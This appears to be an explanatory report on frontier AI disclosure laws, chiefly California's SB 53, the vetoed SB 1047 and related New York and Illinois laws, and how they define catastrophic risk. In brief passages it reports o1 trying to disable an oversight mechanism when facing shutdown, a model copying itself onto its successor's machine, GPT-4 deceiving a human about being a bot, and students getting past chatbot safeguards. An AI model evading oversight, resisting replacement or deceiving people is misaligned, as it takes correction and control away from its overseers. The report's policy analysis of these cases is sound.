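# Disclosure Laws for Frontier AI Developers and Catastrophic Public-Safety Risk

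## Disclosure as a way of regulating dangerous AI

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to assess whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe, publish how they manage that risk, and report serious incidents to a government. California passed the first American one, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes comparable duties and also requires developers to reduce the risks. The American laws mostly let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

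### Which models and which companies

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the amount of computation in training instead. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to adjust a model after its initial training.

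This total is the model's training computation, or "training compute". According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler favor training computation as the measure for practical reasons. More computation tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if misused. A developer can estimate the amount before training begins, whereas, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. Outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the amount. And because computation costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms.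 Heim and Koessler still call computation a crude proxy for risk, and think it should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Little evidence supports setting the threshold at 10^26 training operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used that number, while the European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found nothing in the machine-learning literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe. Supporters of an earlier California bill had intended the threshold to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

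A fixed threshold for training compute can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, which performs better when given more computation while answering (called inference). A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to inference. It also suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or tries many answers. A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, expects so many models to pass any given threshold that regulators will have to raise it or deal with the larger number.

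Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather set thresholds for companies than for models, for example by covering companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Companies change more slowly than models, and some dangers have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm, for instance, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, gives two reasons to be warier of company size: small firms can build very influential models, as China's DeepSeek did, and a size test may cover big companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

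SB 53 uses both tests. Its heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", defined as a frontier model developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, noted that few models were over the computation threshold when the law passed. A small company with a dangerous model has lighter duties, or none if it trained the model with too little computation to reach the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that California may then need another law.

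### System cards and risk assessments

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a frontier model. The card is the company's own account of how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. Under SB 53, it can also serve as the transparency report that the law requires at release.

The risk assessment matters most here. The company typically names a harm, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, and decides what level of capability would call for stronger safeguards. It then tests the model on related tasks and judges whether the model has reached that level. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that, based on several biology tests, the models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because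 it could not rule out that the model needed them. Each company was applying a threshold it had written itself. Bommasani and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that the risk was growing.

### Six ways to write one rule

Governments had ways other than disclosure to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort safety rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. The government can require the firm to plan (a management-based rule), tell it which methods to use (a prescribed technique), or tell it what result to reach (a performance standard). Governments can also require a license before an activity starts, or let courts hold firms liable after harm occurs.

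How to classify disclosure depends on what lawmakers want from it. If they only want to inform the public, Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as a goal and not as a method of regulation. If lawmakers hope that having to gather and publish the facts will change how managers run the firm, disclosure is a simple kind of management-based rule.

Suppose a legislature wants to keep frontier models from helping people make biological weapons. The rules below are invented.

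| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and publish the results before release. | Nobody, as a matter of law. The developer may release the model whatever the results. |
| Management-based | Write a plan that names the tests, the result that would call for safeguards, and the safeguards. Publish the plan and follow it. | The developer. The state can punish it for breaking its own plan. |
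| Performance standard | Show that novices using the model do no better on a set laboratory-planning test than novices using a search engine. | The government, which sets the pass mark. The developer chooses how to reach it. |
| Prescribed technique | Remove a listed set of virology papers from the training data, and run an approved filter on every biology question. | The government, which chooses the method. |
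| Licensing | Send the evidence to an agency, and release nothing until it grants a license. | The agency, case by case. |
| Liability | Pay the victims if someone uses the model in an attack and the company failed to take reasonable care. | A court, after the attack. |

SB 53 falls mostly in the first two rows. Performance standards, prescribed techniques and licenses are substantive safety standards, because under each the government decides what a developer must achieve, must do or may not do.

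Each of these approaches has a weakness. The legislature wants to limit the chance of an attack, but nobody can measure that directly, so the performance standard in the table limits a capability instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and training computation as a more distant one. A model could pass the novice test and still greatly help a trained biologist. An inspector can easily check for an approved filter, but the filter may be useless for next year's models. A licensing agency can judge each case on its merits, but only if it has enough staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a licensing regime in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky systems. Something similar may already exist without a statute. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy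 group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria that it has not specified.

Coglianese and Lazer note that liability sometimes fails to make firms careful enough. For biological weapons, one reason is that no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

In Coglianese and Lazer's test for choosing among the kinds of rule, a performance standard is workable if the government can measure the result cheaply, and a prescribed technique is workable if the firms are alike and their technology is stable. The case for a management-based rule is strongest when neither condition holds, because the firms know things that would be expensive for the government to find out. Frontier AI looks like a clear example of this.

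Their model of the firm's choice shows that requiring a firm to plan may not be enough. Let C be what it costs the firm to make a plan, and M the firm's net gain from carrying it out, which it discovers only by planning. If the expected value of M is greater than C, the firm will plan without any law. If the expected value is smaller than C but M turns out to be positive, the government need only force the firm to plan, because the firm will then carry out the plan in its own interest. If M is negative, the firm will shelve the plan unless the penalty P for doing so is larger than the loss from carrying it out (M + P > 0).

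Safeguards against biological misuse may well have a negative M for some developers, because they cost money, get in the way of honest biologists, and mostly protect people who are not customers. Publication can raise M if customers, investors or staff turn against a careless company, and other industries offer some evidence on how often that happens. Otherwise, the effect of disclosure depends entirely on P and on whether the plan contained anything demanding.

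### The case for starting with disclosure

Developers know far more about their models than governments do. They can examine unreleased models and failed tests, while an agency mostly depends on what developers choose to hand over. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and recommend management-based rules.

It is also hard to measure how dangerous a model is. In mid-2025 Bommasani and colleagues described the methods for evaluating models as nascent and ad hoc. Models could often detect that they were being tested, so a test might understate the danger. Experts who looked at the same partial evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control disagreed about whether such harms were decades away or could come within months. A legislature that set a passing score under those conditions would have had little idea how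 safe a passing model was.

Bommasani and colleagues take the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early, on little evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for better evidence, capabilities may jump before it has time to prepare. The computation threshold is a small example of the risk of acting early, since the o1 models undercut its rationale within a year of the executive order.

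Disclosure is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing the missing evidence while the debate continues. It requires fairly little extra work, because companies already collect much of the information for their own use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence base for future regulation without halting the technology's development. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still defends the approach a year after the law passed, although by then some of the risks that were once hypothetical had been documented. It adds that public bodies must be able to verify what the companies tell them.

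Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to learn how large the risks are. They warn against laws that apply only once a model proves dangerous, since developers would have a reason not to look for danger. This seems to me their strongest practical point, but it also counts against disclosure, because a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to search less hard.

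Not everyone who sees this gap in knowledge concludes that regulation should start with disclosure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from much the same premises: the risks are poorly understood, regulators lack expertise and information, and specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. It therefore recommends binding principles from the outset, such as a requirement that frontier AI be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how companies comply, and regulators would add more specific rules as they learn. On this view, regulators can impose a general safety duty before they know enough to write detailed rules.

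Disclosure helps only if someone can act on the information. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Because a catastrophe cannot be undone, the evidence may also come too late to be useful.

The main laws and events, by date:

- October 2023: President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, sets a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.
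- May 2024: The European Union passes the AI Act.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill with a binding duty of care.
- June 2025: Bommasani and colleagues publish the California report.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.
- By November 2026: New York and Illinois have similar laws, and AI models have broken into outside databases, as Ziosi reports.
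- 1 January 2027: California's agencies begin their yearly reports under SB 53.

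## SB 1047, the binding duty California vetoed in 2024

A year before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, as SB 53 now does. It would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts what California should do instead. Wiener then based SB 53 on their report.

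### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds. The dollar thresholds could rise only with inflation, so a startup training cheaper models would have stayed outside the bill unless the legislature passed another law.

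The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harm" that a covered model caused or materially enabled. It listed four kinds:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties.
- A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, and the attacks cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.
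- A model acting with limited human oversight does harm on the same scale, through conduct that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence).
- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity.

The bill did not define mass casualties. The last item in its list of critical harms could cover unforeseen dangers, whereas SB 53 has a closed list and different numerical thresholds. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm from a model that repeated a textbook.

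Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe tests, safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for a third party to replicate its tests, and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards.

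"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Guide to SB 1047*, this standard did not require a developer to prove anything or to prevent every harm. The bill required courts to consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could follow its protocol fully and still break the law if the protocol was poor. The comparison with competitors was a weak point, since a court might have accepted a low standard of care if every developer had the same one.

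The bill would also have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would have barred any other use of such a model too, except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A company could therefore have broken the law by using the model internally to write software.

The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model they controlled. When using this capability, they would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out enough computation to train a covered model would have had to record customers' identities and be able to cut off their access.

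From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish the auditor's report with redactions. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, including an assessment of the risk that following the protocol might not be enough. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Such incidents included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener has since argued that the bill would have covered the 2026 breach at Hugging Face.

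The attorney general could sue over any violation and seek an injunction before a disaster occurred. The largest fines applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the market price of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, that means $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

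| Provision | Kind of rule | Who would have judged compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No release or use of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Substantive safety standard | A court |
| Reasonable care in planning and in adding safeguards | Substantive safety standard, in general terms | A court, partly by comparison with other developers |
| Shutdown capability and cybersecurity | Substantive safety standard: a measure every developer must have | The auditor, then a court |
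| Written protocol, testing and yearly review | Management-based rule | The auditor, against the developer's own plan and the law |
| Published protocol and audit report, compliance statement, incident reports | Disclosure rule | The attorney general and the public |

The bill's substantive standards would have been binding but vague. No agency would have set a threshold for compliance, and developers would not have needed permission to release a model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly state guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, but courts would have made the final decision on what counted as unreasonable.

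### The arguments of 2024

Supporters argued that the bill mostly turned existing promises into law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* quotes that promise and praises the bill for not prescribing how to keep it. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) calls the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stresses that it has no licensing regime.

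AI companies disagreed about SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. After getting many of the amendments it had asked for, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

The best-known objection was that the risks were speculative. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom against the bill, calling its underlying concerns "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, had already complained to Wiener, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that the bill largely ignored demonstrable problems such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst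 growing chorus of opposition* (2024) compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

Wiener answered Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banks, not killer robots, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified weapons risks from their own models. He also listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature that were meant to address the problems she named. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, replied to the eight members of Congress on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He was surprised that a gridlocked Congress would try to obstruct a state.

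Much of this disagreement was about timing. Wiener's evidence on pathogens was largely a forecast by a biologist who expected that models would soon be able to create new ones. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis friendly to the bill, described it as covering models "not yet known to exist". The members of Congress were right that no such harm had occurred, but it does not follow that the legislature should have waited for one.

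Lofgren also argued that the standards the bill referred to did not yet exist, and that Congress should write the rules. Wiener pointed to draft guidance that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in July, and wrote that if lawmakers waited for completely clear standards, they would never pass anything. He also noted that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks.

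Some opponents accepted that AI could be dangerous but thought the bill regulated the wrong people. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition organized by a technology trade group, described the bill's focus on developing models, rather than misusing them, as a fundamental problem. The supporters' best answer was the Seoul promises, in which the developers had already agreed to control these risks during development. A law that punishes only misuse also does little to deter a terrorist who does not expect to survive the attack.

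The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees", liability regardless of culpability, and "kill switches". The complaint about guarantees better fits the June version of the bill, which required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. By September, when the Chamber wrote, the standard was reasonable care. The complaint about culpability is stronger because, read literally, the prohibition on release applied if an unreasonable risk existed, however careful the developer had been.

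Wiener replied that a developer had no duty to shut down copies outside its possession, such as those made after it released a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. The concern about open models remained, because a developer still had to consider before release what others might do by modifying the model, and it could not take the weights back.

Opponents also predicted that the bill would hurt innovation and drive companies out of the state. Wiener answered that the $100 million threshold excluded startups, that people had said the same about California's privacy law, and that moving would not free companies from the bill's duties, which applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models.

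### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design but rejected two of the main arguments against it. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe.

Governor Gavin Newsom thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

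He also objected that the bill ignored where a company deployed a system, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". That concern makes sense for AI that screens job applicants or handles sensitive data, where much of the danger comes from the setting. It applies less to the harms in this bill, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if its owner sells it for a harmless purpose, such as homework help.

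The governor's last reason for the veto was that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He added that the veto left companies free of binding restrictions from American policymakers as they built an extremely powerful technology. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that regulation should be based on empirical data and come from the federal government.

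### How the working group arrived at "trust but verify"

Newsom assigned the missing analysis to a working group led by three academics: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June.

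Given that background, the report is surprisingly sympathetic to the case for acting early. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, not only harm that has already happened. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm.

Bommasani and colleagues based their account of the state of the technology mainly on Bengio's international report, to which 96 experts contributed, and on the companies' own test results. Several of these results had appeared since the veto. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on one test. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. There was also early evidence on loss of control. In one experiment, OpenAI's o1 tried to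 disable an oversight mechanism 5 percent of the time when given information indicating that it would be shut down. Bommasani and colleagues took these experiments as a warning that developers might find it hard to measure what their models can do or to keep control of them, not as a sign of immediate danger.

Bommasani and colleagues draw the phrase "trust but verify" from the history of other industries. Tobacco companies' research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. ExxonMobil's scientists modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In both cases the industry had the best information and a financial reason to misrepresent it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should use developers' expertise but have outsiders check the developers'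 claims. They say that AI companies may not have the same motives, and some commenters objected that AI companies already publish far more than tobacco or oil companies did.

The companies published little about some subjects, however. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models after release. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended more public disclosure about training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects on society.

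The group proposed several sources of verification. Independent researchers would get legal protection for testing models, because many companies could ban or sue testers under their terms of service. Whistleblower protection might cover warnings about dangerous conduct that broke no law, as SB 1047's would have. Developers would have to report harmful incidents to the government, and users could report them voluntarily. The group advised starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, so that trivial reports would not bury important ones, and widening it as the state learned more.

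The group took no position on any bill and left open the central question of SB 1047, which was how much risk is too much and whether the law should ever stop a release. It thought disclosure would help show whether the state needed to do more to reduce risks to an acceptable level. It called third-party assessment essential but did not settle whether it should be mandatory. Commenters warned that there were few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards for them. The group also did not decide which tests were trustworthy enough to write into law. It wanted oversight of models that companies use internally but proposed no specific rule for them.

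Three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53, until then a smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing. According to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the new provisions drew on the report and turned the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. The version Newsom signed requires neither a shutdown capability nor an independent audit.

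## Which harms California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic

SB 53 replaced SB 1047's "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". Large frontier developers have to assess these risks, publish how they manage them, and summarize for the state any that arise from internal use. They can omit any other danger from those documents, however serious. The term also affects which incidents a company must report and which employee warnings the law protects.

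### The definition, part by part

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things in that incident, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

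The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no probability above which a risk becomes material. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which averages out to 1,000 deaths a year. One company could argue from the law's wording that this risk is immaterial because the disaster is so unlikely, and another could argue that it is material because of the expected death toll.

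A disaster can count even if the developer is not its main cause. If a terrorist releases a virus with important help from a model, the model has contributed, even though the terrorist is mainly to blame. The developer's contribution can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. Storage matters because thieves could copy a poorly guarded model and misuse it. "Use" covers models that a company runs only internally.

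The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records that three trade groups asked the legislature to exempt developers from duties for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. The final text has no such exemption, so a developer that lets anyone download its model may still have to consider what others could turn it into.

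Deaths and serious injuries count together on the most natural reading, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be "tangible or intangible", which presumably includes data and money in the bank. Sales that a company loses while its computers are down are not obviously property.

The law also leaves "incident" undefined. The release of a pathogen is presumably one incident even if people go on dying for months. It is less clear whether ten break-ins by the same model at ten banks are one incident or ten.

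The model must have done at least one of these things:

- It gave "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

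Under SB 53, a model's help with a weapon counts even if a human closely directs the model. Its cyberattacks and crimes count only if no human meaningfully oversees it. Evading control counts even if the model commits no crime.

The committee justified this list with the governor's working group's concept of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what earlier technology already made possible. A search engine can point someone to papers about deadly pathogens, but the committee argued that a frontier model can combine the information and guide the person through making a new pathogen. Likewise, a large cyberattack used to require a skilled computer scientist, but a model can find the weak points and write the code by itself.

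The evidence behind the list was suggestive but not conclusive. The committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students explored whether chatbots could help people without scientific training cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the students got past the chatbots' safeguards and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, with protocols for making them. Nobody tried to make one, so the exercise did not show that a novice could follow the protocols.

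The committee relied on laboratory tests for evasion of control. In one, GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. In another, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version. The committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about how much danger such behavior indicates.

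Four exclusions narrow the definition further:

- **Public information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. Repeating a recipe from a library book is therefore exempt, but combining a hundred scattered papers into one set of instructions may not be. A developer also cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer.
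- **The federal government.** Its lawful activity does not count, which would exempt a lawful military operation. The exclusion does not extend to state or foreign governments.
- **Other software.** Harm from a frontier model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it.
- **Share prices.** A loss in the value of equity is not damage to property.

### Five invented events

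| Event | Does it count? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist makes and releases a pathogen with expert-level help from a frontier model. Sixty people die. | Yes | More than 50 deaths in one incident, after help with a weapon |
| The same attack kills 40 people. Everyone else who falls ill recovers quickly. | No | The casualty threshold |
| Over a year, 200 people in different places kill themselves after conversations with a chatbot. | No | The single incident |
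| A criminal directs a frontier model through a cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of property. | Probably not | The human direction |
| The release of a new model wipes $50 billion off the share prices of software companies. | No | The exclusion for equity |

The two pathogen attacks differ less than they appear to in the table. Eleven survivors with lasting lung damage would probably put the smaller one over the threshold. More importantly, a developer has to judge the risk before anyone is hurt. A model that can help someone kill 40 people with a pathogen can probably help someone kill 60, since the toll depends partly on where the attacker releases it and how quickly doctors respond. The developer should therefore assess the same risk in both cases. The exact number of deaths matters mainly afterwards, when the developer works out whether it has an incident to report.

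The chatbot deaths would probably not count as catastrophic under SB 53 even if a court added them together. The chatbot did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and a prosecutor would struggle to describe the conversations as murder.

The cyberattack is the least certain case. If the criminal only names a target and leaves the model to work alone for a week, a court might find that the human oversight was not meaningful. If the criminal tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the attorney general might also argue that it had evaded its developer's control. That reading seems strained, because the model would still be obeying its user, but SB 53 requires courts to construe the law liberally.

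Leaving out attacks that humans direct is odd, because the legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks from malicious uses and malfunctions. A hacker using a model as a tool is an obvious example of malicious use, but the definition mostly excludes this case unless the hacker stops supervising the model.

The equity exclusion applies only to the fall in share prices. If a model stole $1.2 billion from a bank on its own and the bank's shares then fell, the theft would still count.

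### How the thresholds changed

Lawmakers in California and New York tried several versions before arriving at the same one.

| Text | People killed or seriously hurt | Damage | Limited to one incident? | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text, 2024 | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million (weapons counted only for casualties) | No | – |
| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | No: a "scheme, or course of conduct" could also count | To capture only the most dire situations |
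| SB 53, committee amendments, July 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | None: part of a set of "clarifying" amendments |
| SB 53, as signed | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Opponents' concerns |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | – |
| New York's law as amended in 2026, and Illinois's law | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | In New York, a compromise with the governor |

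In an analysis also titled *SB 53* (2025), written for a July 2025 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described 100 casualties and $1 billion as a high threshold. It then listed the cut from 100 casualties to 50 among "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The cut was more than a clarification, because it extended the definition to attacks like the invented one with 60 deaths, which the earlier draft would have excluded.

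The damage threshold, however, is higher in SB 53 than in the California Legislature's 2024 bill. An autonomous attack that did $700 million of damage to a power grid would have been a critical harm under the 2024 bill, but it does not count as catastrophic under SB 53 unless it also kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

Changes to the wording probably mattered more than the numbers. The July draft of SB 53 counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so it would have included the hypothetical attack directed by a criminal. By September, the model had to act without meaningful human oversight for an attack to count. According to the September analysis, the legislature had narrowed several definitions and added the exclusions to address opposition. It had also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which might have let prosecutors add up related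 incidents.

The range of crimes also narrowed. SB 1047 included conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The July draft of SB 53 listed extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony". The final law lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started from a definition closer to SB 1047's. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that lawmakers passed in 2025 covered weapons and autonomous crimes that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". For autonomous crimes, that version replaced the bill's original phrase "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human intervention", a change similar to California's.

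The 2025 text also had a stricter test when a human misused the model. According to the New York State Senate's copy, the harm counted against the developer only if, among other conditions, the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" and the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities. SB 53 has no separate test for human misuse, so a developer's contribution to a terrorist attack need only be material.

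Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise she then reached with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, which kept some of New York's provisions but took much of its text from California. The resulting amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeat California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusion for share prices.

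The compromise widened New York's definition in some ways and narrowed it in others. An attack that kills 60 people now counts, the list now includes a model's evasion of control, and the "substantial factor" test for human misuse is gone. But harm spread over several incidents no longer counts, and far fewer crimes qualify. In 2026, Illinois adopted a definition that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. This helps developers, who can assess the same set of risks for all three states, but it also means that any gap in California's definition now exists in New York's and Illinois's.

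### What the definition assumes

The definition works best for a catastrophe that comes from one of the largest models, happens in one traceable event, and takes a form lawmakers had foreseen by 2025.

The argument for focusing on the largest models is that new abilities tend to appear in them first. The committee attributed most progress in AI to scaling, or training models with more resources. If one of the largest models can help a novice make a virus, smaller models will probably be able to do so later, so assessing the large model gives everyone some warning. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

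Some of the committee's own evidence involves AI systems that SB 53 would not cover. To illustrate the danger from chemical weapons, the committee cited a 2022 experiment with an AI system for designing drugs. Researchers changed the system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Some were new molecules that might be deadlier than any known agent. Making them would still have been a serious obstacle. But the system was a specialized tool, not a general-purpose model, so SB 53 would not have required its developer to assess anything. The chatbots in the 2023 MIT exercise were probably below the computation threshold too.

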